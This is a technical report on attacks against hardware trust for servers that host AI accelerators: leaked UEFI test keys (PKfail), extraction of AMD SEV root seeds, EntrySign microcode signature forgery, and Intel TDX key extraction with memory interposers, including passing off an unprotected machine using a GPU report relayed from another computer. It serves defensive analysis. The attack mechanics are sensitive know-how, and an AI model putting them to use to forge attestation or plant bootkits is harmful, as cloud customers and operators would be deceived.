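Someone with the private half of the PK can add their own KEK and use it to approve any boot software. They can also remove known malicious programs from the forbidden list. Secure Boot stays on and works as designed, but it lets the malicious software run because that software is now on the approved list.

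Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) demonstrated this on a small Gigabyte desktop computer, with both Windows 11 and Linux. The attack required the private key and administrator-level access to the machine, but no software exploit. Standard tools for managing Secure Boot were enough. The program standing in for malware only printed a message before handing control back to the normal boot loader.

### A test key in finished products

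Many computer makers build their firmware on code from American Megatrends International (AMI). The code included a test PK so that makers could try Secure Boot during development, and AMI expected them to replace it before selling any products. Many products shipped with the test PK anyway, although AMI had named its certificate "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK".

The warning had no effect because only a person would read it. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), an advisory from a US-based center that coordinates vulnerability reports, explains that UEFI had no check to stop a test key from reaching a finished product. Expiry dates didn't help either, since makers were still releasing firmware in June 2024 with a test certificate that had expired in November 2021.

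*PKfail* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2024) dates the leak to January 18, 2023, when a repository called Ryzen2000_4000 appeared on GitHub. It contained AMI's code, firmware from the hardware maker AAEON, and private keys. The private half of the PK was in an encrypted file with a four-character password, which any password-cracking tool could guess. The owner deleted the repository in May, and on June 6 AMI had GitHub take down the remaining copies.

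The private PK in the files went largely unnoticed. Binarly, which says it was the first to report the key, told CERT/CC only in April 2024. For more than a year, anyone who had kept a copy could have used the key while the affected makers continued to ship products that trusted it.

The underlying mistake had been public since at least 2016, when it received a vulnerability number after test keys turned up in Lenovo products. Binarly found that affected releases became less common from 2017 to 2020 and then more common again, perhaps because the industry had forgotten about the mistake. A firmware distribution service for Linux added an automatic check in 2019, but it missed keys in compressed parts of a file.

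### How many products

Binarly searched about 80,000 firmware images from the previous decade. More than 10 percent had an untrusted test key as their PK, as did 8 percent of the images from the last four years. The affected images dated from May 2012 to June 2024 and used 22 different test keys. Binarly put the number of affected devices at almost 850 in its report and almost 900 in the accompanying announcement.

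The private half of only one of those 22 keys is known to have leaked. Binarly does not label it in its table of the most common keys, but says that it first appeared in April 2018, and only one key in the table has that date. Binarly found that key in 364 products from Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. To attack the other products, someone would need a private key that AMI and perhaps some of its customers have, but that has not appeared in public.

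### Servers built for accelerators

Binarly's list of affected devices includes servers built to hold Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Two of them, Gigabyte's G492-ID0 and G492-ZD2, had what appears to be the leaked key. Gigabyte lists both with eight A100 GPUs, the first with two Intel Xeon processors and the second with AMD processors. The affected firmware for the G492-ID0 was about two months old when Binarly published its report.

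The newer G593-ZD2, which Gigabyte's *G593-ZD2-AAX1* lists with eight H100s, was also affected, but by a different test key that is not known to have leaked. Its owners therefore faced less risk, although they were still trusting a key that AMI never meant for real machines.

These are model names, and Binarly had no data on how many machines of each model were in use or whether Secure Boot was on. A machine with Secure Boot off would have been no safer, since it would start unsigned software and an attacker would not need a key.

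Manufacturers confirmed that servers were affected. Giga Computing's *PKfail Vulnerability* (2024), a notice from Gigabyte's server business, covers platforms with AMD, Intel, Ampere, Marvell and Nvidia Grace processors. Fujitsu told CERT/CC that its affected products were data-center servers.

Binarly later found a similar problem in the management controllers of some Supermicro servers. A management controller is a separate computer that lets administrators run a server remotely, even when the server's main processor is off. Part of the controllers' firmware was signed with a key labeled "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST". Supermicro rejected the finding, saying that the key had not leaked and that it protected the key as carefully as its production keys. Binarly accepts the first point but doubts the second. When Binarly checked again in 2025, Supermicro had not changed the firmware.

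### Replacing the top key

PKfail is much easier to repair than the MSI leak. The four databases are in rewritable memory, so a firmware update can install a new PK, and the old one then stops working on that machine. Owners can also replace the test keys themselves with a tool released by Microsoft and its partners. Binarly advises treating the other three databases as compromised too, since an intruder may already have used the old PK to add entries to them.

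Replacing the PK works only if the layer below it is secure. On a board with a leaked Boot Guard key, an attacker who can write to the flash memory could install firmware that ignores the new PK.

By July 31, 2024, within a week of Binarly's announcement, Giga Computing had released fixes for most of its platforms, including the processor families used in all three GPU servers above. Supermicro attributes some of its cases to "human error" in *PKFAIL* (2024) and says that all its firmware from 2024 onward has the fix. Some Dell product lines already had code that replaced AMI's values with Dell's own. Intel replied that it no longer supported the products on the list, so their owners have to replace the key themselves.

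AMI told CERT/CC that it supplies test keys for development, not production, and CERT/CC lists it as not affected. It is fair to blame the manufacturers on that basis, but the same mistake at so many companies suggests that AMI's process made it too easy to make. Phoenix Technologies, a rival supplier, said every firmware supplier had at some point worked with a partner who failed to replace a test key.

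Nobody appears to have measured what share of affected machines have been fixed. Binarly's figures count firmware files instead. Matrosov and Pagani reported in October 2025 that almost no firmware released that year was vulnerable. But of the 13,125 firmware images that users had uploaded to Binarly's free checking service by then, 1,380 (10.5 percent) had an untrusted key, and the leaked key was still the most common.

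That share had risen slightly since the spring, when Matrosov and Pagani reported untrusted keys in 1,258 of 12,662 uploads. Of the 463 uploads added between the two counts, 122, or about a quarter, had untrusted keys. People who upload firmware probably suspect a problem already, so this is a poor estimate for machines in general. But the new uploads do suggest that affected firmware was still in circulation more than a year after makers began releasing fixes.

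### What a compromised server can do to its accelerators

A bootkit is malware that starts before the operating system. Matrosov and Pagani demonstrated a bootkit that altered the Windows 11 kernel so that any user could load any driver, even with Secure Boot enabled. An attacker who can do this doesn't need a stolen driver-signing certificate like Nvidia's, because Windows no longer enforces the driver signature check.

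The attacker can then do whatever a malicious driver could to the GPUs and their data, and the bootkit is harder to remove than a driver. CERT/CC warns that such malware can survive restarts and possibly a reinstallation of the operating system, and that most security software can't inspect UEFI firmware. This could be a particular problem for cloud companies that rent out whole servers, because a customer with administrator rights on an affected machine would have had the access that Binarly's attack requires. That customer could have left a bootkit on the machine for the next one, unless the provider checked the firmware between customers. No such case is publicly known.

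As with a malicious driver, the attacker still can't forge an H100's attestation report or make the GPU accept altered firmware. If the GPU still accepts an older, genuine Nvidia firmware release with a known flaw, the server might be able to load it, but attestation would reveal the old version.

GPU attestation would not reveal the bootkit, because it does not cover the server's start-up firmware or operating system. To check those, a customer needs host attestation, which depends on Intel's or AMD's keys.

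## AMD's versioned chip keys and the 2026 extraction of their root seed

AMD's EPYC server processors have a feature called Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which can encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the company running the server can't read it. SEV depends on the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip that starts before the main cores, manages the encryption keys, and signs the attestation reports that show customers whether the protection is on. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes this arrangement as exchanging "trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one."

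An H100's protected mode relies on AMD's SEV or Intel's equivalent. A server operator who forged an AMD report could therefore get a customer to send data to an unprotected virtual machine, even if the GPU's own report was genuine.

### One key for the life of the chip

In AMD's first design, each processor had a single chip endorsement key, which the firmware computed from a 32-byte secret in the chip's fuses. Every report from the chip traced back to this key. AMD ran a public server where customers could look up the key's certificate by the chip's ID number.

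In *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), Buhren, Werling and Seifert extracted the endorsement keys from three first-generation (Naples) EPYC processors. They exploited a flaw in the signature check of the Secure Processor's operating system to load altered firmware, which then read out the keys. The attack required write access to the motherboard's flash memory, which an attacker could get with a flash programmer or, on some boards, remotely through the normal update mechanism. As proof, they signed the paper's title with the extracted keys, and anyone can check those signatures against AMD's certificates.

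AMD fixed the mistake in new firmware, but Naples chips had no rollback protection. An attacker could reinstall the old firmware, which still had a valid AMD signature, on a patched machine and extract the key. Because the endorsement key did not depend on the firmware, a key extracted before an update also still worked afterward.

AMD told the team that it could retire the key that signed the old firmware by changing fuses, which would make chips reject that firmware. The team examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Retiring the signing key would still have left the extracted keys valid.

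A dishonest cloud provider could extract a key from one EPYC processor and use it to vouch for any computer, including one without SEV. The provider did not need the key of the machine that the victim was using. An administrator could also pose as the destination when a virtual machine moved between servers. The source server, even if its firmware had no flaws, would then encrypt the virtual machine's memory with keys that the administrator could recover. Buhren and colleagues gave AMD the three extracted keys so it could revoke their certificates, but an attacker could extract a key from another Naples chip.

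### A different seed for each version

The same paper proposed making the endorsement key depend on the firmware version, so an update would give the chip a new key. AMD adopted a similar design in its third EPYC generation, Milan, along with a stronger form of SEV called SEV-SNP. AMD calls the new key the versioned chip endorsement key.

Each firmware component has a security version number from 0 to 255, which AMD raises when it fixes a security flaw. Each chip has a secret root seed in its fuses. When the chip starts, code in read-only memory hashes the root seed repeatedly and gives the firmware only the result. The number of hashes is the maximum version minus the firmware's version, so newer firmware gets a seed that has been hashed fewer times.

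A maximum of 5 instead of 255 makes the arithmetic easy to follow. If H is the hash function and s₅ is the root seed, the seeds are:

| Firmware version | Hashes applied to the root seed | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | s₅ |
| 4 | 1 | s₄ = H(s₅) |
| 3 | 2 | s₃ = H(s₄) |
| 2 | 3 | s₂ = H(s₃) |
| 1 | 4 | s₁ = H(s₂) |
| 0 | 5 | s₀ = H(s₁) |

Suppose version 2 has a flaw that lets an attacker read s₂. The attacker can hash s₂ to get s₁, then hash s₁ to get s₀, which is enough to sign reports as versions 2, 1 and 0. Signing as version 4 requires s₄. Since s₂ = H(H(s₄)), the attacker would have to reverse the hash function twice, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for SHA-384, which AMD uses. Reinstalling version 2 on a machine that had version 4 doesn't help the attacker, because the read-only code again applies three hashes before the firmware receives anything.

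A customer who hears about the flaw can ask AMD's server for the chip's version 4 certificate and reject any report that doesn't match it. AMD deliberately lets newer firmware compute the older seeds, so that an updated machine can produce reports under an older version number when compatibility requires it.

Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) worked out the real scheme from AMD's firmware in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*. The scheme repeats this process for several components. The loader's version determines what the loader receives, and similar chains then add the versions of the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode, so the final key depends on all of these versions. An extra hash between chains, with zeros in front of its input, keeps one component's seeds from also being another's. The loader actually receives the seed for the version just below its own, along with this extra hash of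 its own seed, but the limit on what old firmware can compute is the same.

The scheme fails completely if anyone gets the root seed. In the example, whoever has s₅ can compute every other seed in the table.

### The root seed by physical attack

Buhren and Krachenfels attacked a Milan chip with physical access and about $42 of equipment. They disturbed the chip's supply voltage during start-up until it accepted their public key in place of AMD's. They could then sign their own firmware, give it version number 255, and receive seeds from which they could compute the chip's key for every version. Once tuned, the attack took an average of about 46 minutes to succeed on Milan. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement.

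SEV is not designed to stop attacks of this kind. As Asad and colleagues explain, its design assumes that the cloud company's software may be malicious but that the company will not attack the silicon. That assumption protects customers less than it appears to, because an attacker can buy an EPYC processor, extract its keys on a workbench, and use them to impersonate a server somewhere else, without touching the machine that the customer believes is running the work.

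### The root seed by software alone

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the root seed from an EPYC 7413, a Milan processor, without a physical attack or special equipment. Their attack requires full administrator rights on the server and the ability to rewrite its firmware flash, which the server's management controller can provide remotely. A cloud company's administrators may well have both, and SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from them.

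The 2026 extraction combines two flaws. The first, which Shen and Qin call MilanLaunchy, bypasses Milan's firmware signature check. Milan's read-only code checked AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware file but did not check the decrypted result. By interfering with the decryption, an attacker could make the chip run code that AMD had never signed while the file's signature remained valid. AMD had disclosed this weakness in 2021 with almost no technical detail, and Shen and Qin were the first to exploit it successfully. On its own, the flaw exposes only the seed for the lowest firmware version.

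Shen and Qin call the other flaw BadFuse. Once start-up is under way, Milan blocks software from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but not from writing to them. They found two ways to use this write access to obtain the seed. In one, they used the fuses to make the chip trust their own public key, which let them run firmware marked as version 255. In the other, they deduced the seed from how the chip's keys changed when they altered its fuses.

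Either way, the attacker gets that chip's root seed and can forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not released yet. No update can fix this, because AMD can't change the seed in a chip already in use. Each chip has its own seed, so extracting one does not expose the others. But as with the older endorsement keys, one seed is enough to impersonate a genuine machine.

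The 2021 attack already achieved the same thing for a forger willing to buy a chip and solder wires to a motherboard. The 2026 attack matters more because it is a kind of attack that AMD claims SEV-SNP stops, and because it works on servers that the attacker can reach only over a network.

The result applies to Milan. On AMD's next two architectures, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the chip also checks a hash of the decrypted firmware, which stops MilanLaunchy. Even if the fuses on these chips are writable, an attacker would need another way to run code on the Secure Processor to exploit them. The server on which Gu and colleagues studied the H100 used Zen 4 processors. AMD has a separate root key for each architecture, so customers can tell the generations apart and reject every report from a Milan chip while still accepting reports from newer chips.

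### AMD's reply, and what "patched" means

Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD on April 8, 2026. Three weeks later, AMD answered that its internal expert "doesn't believes any action is necessary on this ticket" because an attacker has to use MilanLaunchy first, which exploits a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed.

In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, a security brief from May 12, 2026, AMD calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and says the attack is not possible on firmware from release MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onward. Shen and Qin write that the flaw is permanently exploitable. Both are correct, because AMD is describing the new firmware and Shen and Qin are describing the chip.

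With that release, AMD stopped shipping encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the loader's security version number. A machine running the new firmware is not vulnerable to the attack. But the mistake is in read-only code that AMD can't change, and a Milan chip will still load the older firmware. An attacker with access to the flash memory can therefore reinstall that firmware at any time and make the machine vulnerable again.

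This repair was sound for SEV-SNP customers as long as the root seed stayed secret. An attacker who loaded the old firmware got only the seed for the lowest version, and customers who required a newer version would reject the attacker's reports. BadFuse removes that safeguard because the attacker can use the old firmware to extract the root seed and then sign as any version. BadFuse does depend on an earlier flaw, as AMD says, but on Milan the people SEV-SNP is supposed to guard against can always exploit that flaw. The dependence is therefore a poor reason to do nothing, although for chips already sold it is hard to see what AMD could do beyond warning customers and withdrawing certificates.

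The 2021 repair did not protect owners who don't check attestation reports. It also did not protect the Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors, which have the same read-only code but no versioned keys. An attacker who reaches one of these machines before its owner does, for instance during shipping, could plant firmware that starts the operating system normally. For the workstation chips, AMD recommends platform controls that prevent unauthorized changes to the flash memory.

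### What a thief could do with AMD's signing key

Shen and Qin's paper is about flaws in a chip, but it supports an inference about stolen vendor keys. They point out that obtaining the seed for version 255 is equivalent to obtaining the root seed. The 2021 attack and one of the two 2026 methods obtained that seed by making the chip accept a public key that wasn't AMD's. A thief with AMD's firmware signing key could skip that step. The thief would sign firmware marked as version 255 and install it on a Milan server, and the chip would provide the seed as designed.

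More generally, where a chip's key depends only on a version number, anyone who can sign firmware at the highest version can obtain the seed of any chip they control. In the small example, the thief marks the firmware as version 5, so the chip applies no hashes. The hash chain protects against old firmware with accidental flaws, but not against new firmware from a thief, because the chip trusts any version number that carries a valid signature.

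The thief might not need a copy of the key, since it would be enough to trick AMD's signing system into signing one malicious file. That file would work on every chip that accepts the key. AMD could later use fuses to stop chips from loading the file, but seeds already extracted would stay valid, as the Naples endorsement keys did.

A thief who stole AMD's signing key might not need any seeds. Buhren and Krachenfels found that the root key for AMD's attestation certificates also authenticates the Secure Processor's operating system. Anyone who held its private half could create certificates for chips that do not exist.

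AMD's certificate server may be a target too. In the 2019 proposal for versioned keys, the server computes each chip's keys from that chip's fused secret, so AMD would have to keep a copy of that secret. AMD's real server probably does something similar, because it can issue certificates for firmware released long after a chip left the factory. If so, a break-in at AMD could expose the seeds of many chips at once without a hardware attack.

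### Keys derived from the firmware itself

Both the 2021 and the 2026 papers suggest deriving the chip's key from a measurement of the firmware instead of its version number. An industry standard, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), describes how to do this. The read-only code mixes the firmware's measurement with the chip's fused secret, so altered firmware gets a different key, even if its signature is valid and no matter what version number the thief gives it. The thief can extract that key, but it does not match any certificate for AMD's own firmware.

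Shen and Qin also suggest a smaller change, mixing AMD's public key into the seed. This would defeat an attacker who substitutes a different public key, as they did, but not a thief who had AMD's real signing key, because the thief wouldn't need to replace the public key.

If Gu and colleagues are right, Nvidia's attestation keys already depend on firmware measurements, so a thief with Nvidia's firmware signing key could not use the version 255 shortcut to get the attestation key of genuine firmware. The device identity key may be a weak point because it stays the same whatever firmware the GPU runs. Gu and colleagues infer from Nvidia's patents that only the SEC2 processor can access it. Whether that restriction is enough depends on whether replaceable firmware on SEC2 can ever read the key or can only use it through fixed hardware. Nvidia has not published this detail.

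Graphcore, a British chip company, has disclosed more about its design. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes an AI accelerator whose derived keys all change when the firmware changes, except for the stable device identity. The second-stage bootloader, which Graphcore can update, derives the key pair for that identity. A thief who could sign a bootloader as Graphcore might therefore still obtain the secret behind that identity. This is again an inference, but it suggests that measurement-based keys fully protect a chip only if updatable code cannot access its permanent identity secret.

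Measurement-based keys are also less convenient because every firmware update, even one unrelated to security, changes the key and requires a new certificate. An Nvidia GPU can issue this certificate itself, using its device identity key. AMD's customers get their certificates from AMD's server, which would have to handle every firmware build separately if AMD used measurement-based keys.

AMD would also lose two features that it built into SEV-SNP. An updated machine could no longer produce reports under an older version, and builds released under the same version number could no longer share a key. Buhren and Krachenfels say they can't fully judge how much this would matter without knowing AMD's requirements, but they consider measurement-based keys the more secure design.

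### EntrySign: forged signatures without a stolen key

In 2025, researchers at Google showed that attackers could forge AMD's signatures on microcode without AMD's private key. Microcode is the internal program that controls how a processor's cores carry out instructions. AMD fixes processor bugs by releasing signed microcode patches, and the processor checks each patch's signature before loading it.

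*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, quotes Google's explanation of the flaw, which the researchers named EntrySign. A signature covers only the hash of a file, so anyone who can make another file with the same hash can reuse the signature. AMD used CMAC, a function meant for checking messages between parties who share a secret key, instead of a proper hash function. Anyone who has the CMAC key can construct a second file with the same CMAC output as the first.

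Every AMD processor needed the CMAC key to check patches, so extracting it from one chip would compromise all the others that used it. The researchers found that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example key from the US standards agency NIST's published description of CMAC. AMD had used it until at least Zen 4. With this key, the researchers could create substitute public keys that the processor accepted as AMD's, and patches that matched genuine AMD signatures.

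The attack requires administrator rights on the server, and AMD confirmed that it could cause a virtual machine to lose its SEV protection. Google reported the flaw on September 25, 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on December 17. In January 2025, ASUS revealed the flaw by mentioning the fix in the notes for a motherboard update, before Google and AMD announced the problem on February 3. Google released the details and its tools on March 5, and in April AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors.

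With no stolen key to revoke, AMD replaced CMAC with a secure hash function and had the Secure Processor install the new check before the main cores could load any patches. It also raised the security version numbers, which changed the endorsement key on processors with SEV-SNP, so customers could confirm from an attestation report that a server had the fix. Naples and its successor Rome also received corrected microcode, but their endorsement keys don't change, so customers can't use them to confirm that it is installed.

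The repair has been slow to reach some machines. *EntrySign* (2026), a notice from the makers of Ubuntu Linux, explains that a complete fix requires a firmware update from the server or motherboard manufacturer. A machine without that update can't check signatures in AMD's new format, so it can't load newer microcode. If its Linux kernel is up to date, it stays on the last compatible release, from October 2025, and misses any later fixes from AMD.

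On Milan, the evidence that a server has the fix depends on a root seed that attackers can now extract. An operator who has extracted that seed can run forged microcode and still sign a report listing the corrected version.

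## Extracted Intel attestation keys and the GPUs that rely on them

Many servers that offer the H100's protected mode depend on Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's counterpart to AMD's SEV. In 2025, researchers with less than $1,000 of equipment extracted the key that TDX's attestation reports rely on from a fully updated Intel server. They then used a genuine Nvidia GPU report to make a computer with no protection appear protected.

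### How Intel certifies a processor

TDX shares its reporting system with an older Intel feature, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects part of a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Intel calls the protected part an enclave. The general name for enclaves and protected virtual machines is trusted execution environments, or TEEs. A TDX report comes about in four steps:

1. Each processor has a provisioning certification key, which plays the same role as a GPU's device identity key. An enclave that Intel wrote and signed, the provisioning certification enclave, uses the private half. Intel issues a certificate for the public half.
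2. Another Intel program, the quoting enclave, creates an attestation key. The provisioning certification enclave signs it.
3. The processor reports the virtual machine's measurements, along with data that the virtual machine supplies, such as the customer's random challenge.
4. The quoting enclave confirms that the report came from its own processor and signs it with the attestation key. The signed report is called a quote.

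Anyone can verify a quote. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a verifier can follow the certificates up to Intel's root, check that Intel's components are at a certain version, and compare the measurements with the expected ones. A machine with every required update gets the status "UpToDate".

The verifier receives only signed data and cannot observe the quoting enclave. Someone who extracts a processor's attestation key can therefore write a quote with any measurements and sign it on a laptop. Someone who extracts the provisioning certification key can also certify any number of new attestation keys. The Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* points out that even processors from other manufacturers could then pass as Intel-protected. The certificates in the forged quote are genuine but belong to the chip the key came from.

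### Foreshadow in 2018

In *Foreshadow* (2018), Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues extracted an attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave. Their attack used only software and required administrator control of the machine. It exploited a flaw in how Intel processors run instructions before confirming that a program may read the data involved. Processors with every update Intel had released still had the flaw, so they passed Intel's checks.

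A stolen key used to be harder to trace. To protect users' privacy, Intel designed its earlier attestation signatures to hide which processor made them, so a verifier could not easily notice that many quotes came from one key. Current quotes can be traced to a certificate for a particular processor.

Intel responded with new microcode and replaced the attestation keys, which was possible because an update could block the attack. The 2025 attacks exploit a part of the processor that Intel cannot update.

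### WireTap and the wires to memory

Processors encrypt the data they send to memory because someone with physical access can intercept it on the motherboard's wires. The consumer version of SGX varied the encryption with every write, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that on servers, the same data stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An eavesdropper who can't decrypt the text can still notice when it repeats and gradually match encrypted values to known ones.

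Intel accepted this weakness so that it could encrypt more memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a way to raise the amount from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

On September 30, 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack on SGX in servers with DDR4 memory. The researchers fitted an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, and recorded the traffic. The attack required physical access and control of the server's operating system. The equipment cost under $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the attestation key took 45 minutes or less.

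WireTap obtained the SGX attestation key of a machine that the researchers described as fully trusted by Intel's checks. Intel's verification library accepted the quotes they forged with it. They used one forged quote to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its data encrypted. The network accepted the quote as proof of a protected machine and sent them the secret seed that its members share.

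Researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published a related attack, Battering RAM, at about the same time. Their interposer changes memory addresses, which lets an attacker read and write SGX-protected memory. Intel (2025) suggests a stronger memory-protection mode, available on some newer Xeons, as additional protection against Battering RAM, but not against WireTap, which only observes memory traffic.

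### TEE.fail and the provisioning key

The WireTap team extended its attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and disclosed the new attack, TEE.fail, on October 28, 2025. The team presented the work as a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6, which include the processors in many H100 servers.

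Earlier research had put the cost of this kind of eavesdropping at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with secondhand parts, an outdated logic analyzer, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. As with WireTap, the attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system.

Accounts differ on how long the attack takes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, estimates about 15 minutes. An article that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls it a "three-minute attack". The two figures may cover different steps, but both are short enough to fit within a maintenance visit.

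TEE.fail extracted the provisioning certification key from a fifth-generation Xeon with UpToDate status. SGX and TDX both depend on that key, so extracting it once let the researchers forge quotes for either. One forged TDX quote contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate. A customer who compared the measurements with expected values would have rejected that quote, but the researchers could just as easily have used the expected values.

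The team also took secrets directly from protected memory without using any Intel key. They extracted a private key from an enclave on the Secret network and used it to get the network's master key. A better-protected quoting enclave would not have prevented this.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. An AMD feature hides a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the host's software, but it doesn't stop someone from reading the encrypted data off the wires. The extracted keys belonged to the program, whereas the 2026 attack on Milan took the root seed behind AMD's attestation.

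### A genuine GPU report from another computer

The customer usually relies on the protected virtual machine to get the GPU's report verified and to set up an encrypted channel to the GPU. The customer checks the CPU's quote to confirm that this virtual machine is genuine and running the expected software, and can then rely on what it reports about the GPU.

Chuang and colleagues tested this arrangement on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running ordinary software packages inside TDX. They attacked two applications, one hosting Jupyter programming notebooks and one providing a chat interface to a language model. Both ran with no protection but passed Nvidia's attestation using a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer.

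The customer's random challenge did not prevent this, because it proves that a GPU signed the report recently but not where that GPU is. Without any leaked Nvidia key, an attacker can pass the challenge to a real H100 elsewhere, collect the signed answer and present it with a forged CPU quote. Every signature is valid, so the customer sends prompts or model weights to a machine whose operator can read them.

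At the time, nothing in the GPU's report tied it to a particular virtual machine or CPU. The June 2026 documentation for Intel's attestation service still describes collecting independent evidence from the CPU and the GPU and then combining it. According to the documentation, the GPU's server "can be local or remote", and no check is listed that both pieces of evidence come from the same computer. The combined result therefore shows that a genuine CPU key and a genuine GPU key each signed something, but not that the two chips work together.

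Linking the CPU's and GPU's reports would help only partly. If the CPU's quote included the GPU's identity, someone with an extracted CPU key could forge that too. The GPU's report could instead identify the software at the other end of its encrypted channel, which would stop attackers from using reports from distant GPUs. But an attacker could still install a real H100 in their own server. The H100 would then have to rely on Intel's certificates, which the attacker can exploit, to distinguish a protected virtual machine from an ordinary program with a stolen key.

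### Intel's recovery process

Intel calls its repair procedure Trusted Computing Base Recovery. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold, including the microcode and Intel's TDX software. When Intel finds a flaw in this base, it releases new signed versions of the affected components, and server owners install them.

As with AMD's versioned keys, updating certain components gives the processor a new provisioning certification key, and Intel issues a certificate for it. Intel also publishes new verification data, so verifiers rate machines that lack the update, and quotes signed with their old keys, as out of date.

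The process is slow. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, owners can install some updates on a running server, but others require new firmware from the server's manufacturer and a full restart. To give owners time to update, Intel's service by default keeps supplying the old verification data for 12 months after Intel discloses a flaw, unless a verifier requests the new data.

For the recovery that Intel began on February 10, 2026, the default changes on February 10, 2027. A verifier on default settings in December 2026 therefore still accepts machines without those fixes as up to date. The delay is convenient for data centers but gives anyone with an old key up to a year of extra use.

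Recovery works when an update fixes the vulnerability that exposed the key, as it did after Foreshadow, but not against interposers. Intel has indicated that microcode can't change the memory encryption of existing processors, so an attacker could install the latest update and extract the new key. *TEE Anchor* concludes that a fix requires changes to the processor's hardware and that waiting for one is not realistic as of 2026.

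Physical security that begins when a server is installed may also come too late. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod raised the case of secondhand processors. Someone could extract a chip's key months or years before selling it and wait to use the key until the chip was in a locked data center, where the buyer's precautions would not stop them from using their copy.

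### The dispute over physical access

In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel wrote that such physical attacks were outside the scope of its memory encryption, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not assign them a vulnerability number. Intel kept this position after TEE.fail. AMD likewise announced no planned mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying that SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

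This limit is reasonable for ordinary cloud computing. Rezabek (2026) points out that in a conventional cloud, the hardware owner, the server manager and the virtual machine operator are usually the same company or are bound by enforceable contracts. Large data centers also have guards, cameras and biometric locks. An insider would have to bring in the equipment, attach it to a live server and leave with the results, and several people would probably notice.

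Schneier disagrees, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that secure enclaves are supposed to address. Chuang and colleagues object more narrowly that Intel and AMD design their protection for data centers where customers trust the operator's physical security, while many blockchain networks use it specifically to avoid trusting operators. Those networks let anyone with a valid attestation quote join, including someone who keeps a server at home and has the tools to tamper with it.

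Intel and AMD warned about this in their technical documents, so it is unfair to accuse them of breaking a promise, but they gave customers no easy way to act on the warning. A standard Intel quote does not show who has the machine. The Ritual engineer writes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that anyone could run Google's published virtual-machine firmware in a basement and get a TDX report that looks just like one from a Google data center. Customers who rely on a data center's guards need some evidence that guards are protecting the machine.

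Excluding physical attacks is hardest to defend when the owner of an AI chip is also the suspected adversary. Suppose a government wants signed reports on what a foreign company is doing with its accelerators. The company owns the servers, can open them at any time, and can afford much more than $1,000. The vendors designed their systems on the assumption that whoever has the hardware won't attack it, but the government wants reports because it doesn't trust the company.

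### Vouching for the machine's owner

After the attacks, every blockchain network that published a response either added some control over who could join or already had one. The simplest such control is a list of approved processors. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had already proposed linking a quote to a known machine through a unique identifier that Intel derives for each CPU.

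Intel has since developed a standard format for such statements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a file declaring that a particular platform belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. The owner or a delegate, not Intel, signs the file, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the file matches the one in the quote. Intel has released open-source tools for making and checking these files.

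An ownership statement keeps out processors that no trusted owner has claimed. It doesn't help if someone extracts the key from a claimed processor, because forged quotes carry that processor's identifier, so the statement covers them too. Intel's tool makes the statements valid for five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to revoke one early. If the machine changes owners, Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset, which gives the platform a new identifier that the old statements don't match.

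These statements are even less useful when the owner is the adversary, because a truthful one would only identify the party already under suspicion. An independent party would have to inspect the hardware. Proof of Cloud, a project that several blockchain companies support, already sends people to confirm that particular processors are in a provider's custody. But each processor needs its own check, which would take a lot of work for a large AI cluster, and a single visit can't rule out tampering before or afterward.

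### One processor's key, many impostors

An extracted key is much less useful to an attacker than Intel's root key, because forgeries made with it all appear to come from one processor. If attestation quotes from that processor arrive from two cities at once, at least one is false. Once someone identifies the processor, Intel can revoke its certificate without affecting other Intel processors.

Someone has to notice the duplicates first, and the system is poorly set up for this. Any customer can verify quotes independently, so there may be no central record of which customers have received quotes from which processor. Until two customers compare identifiers, every impostor can pass as fully updated.

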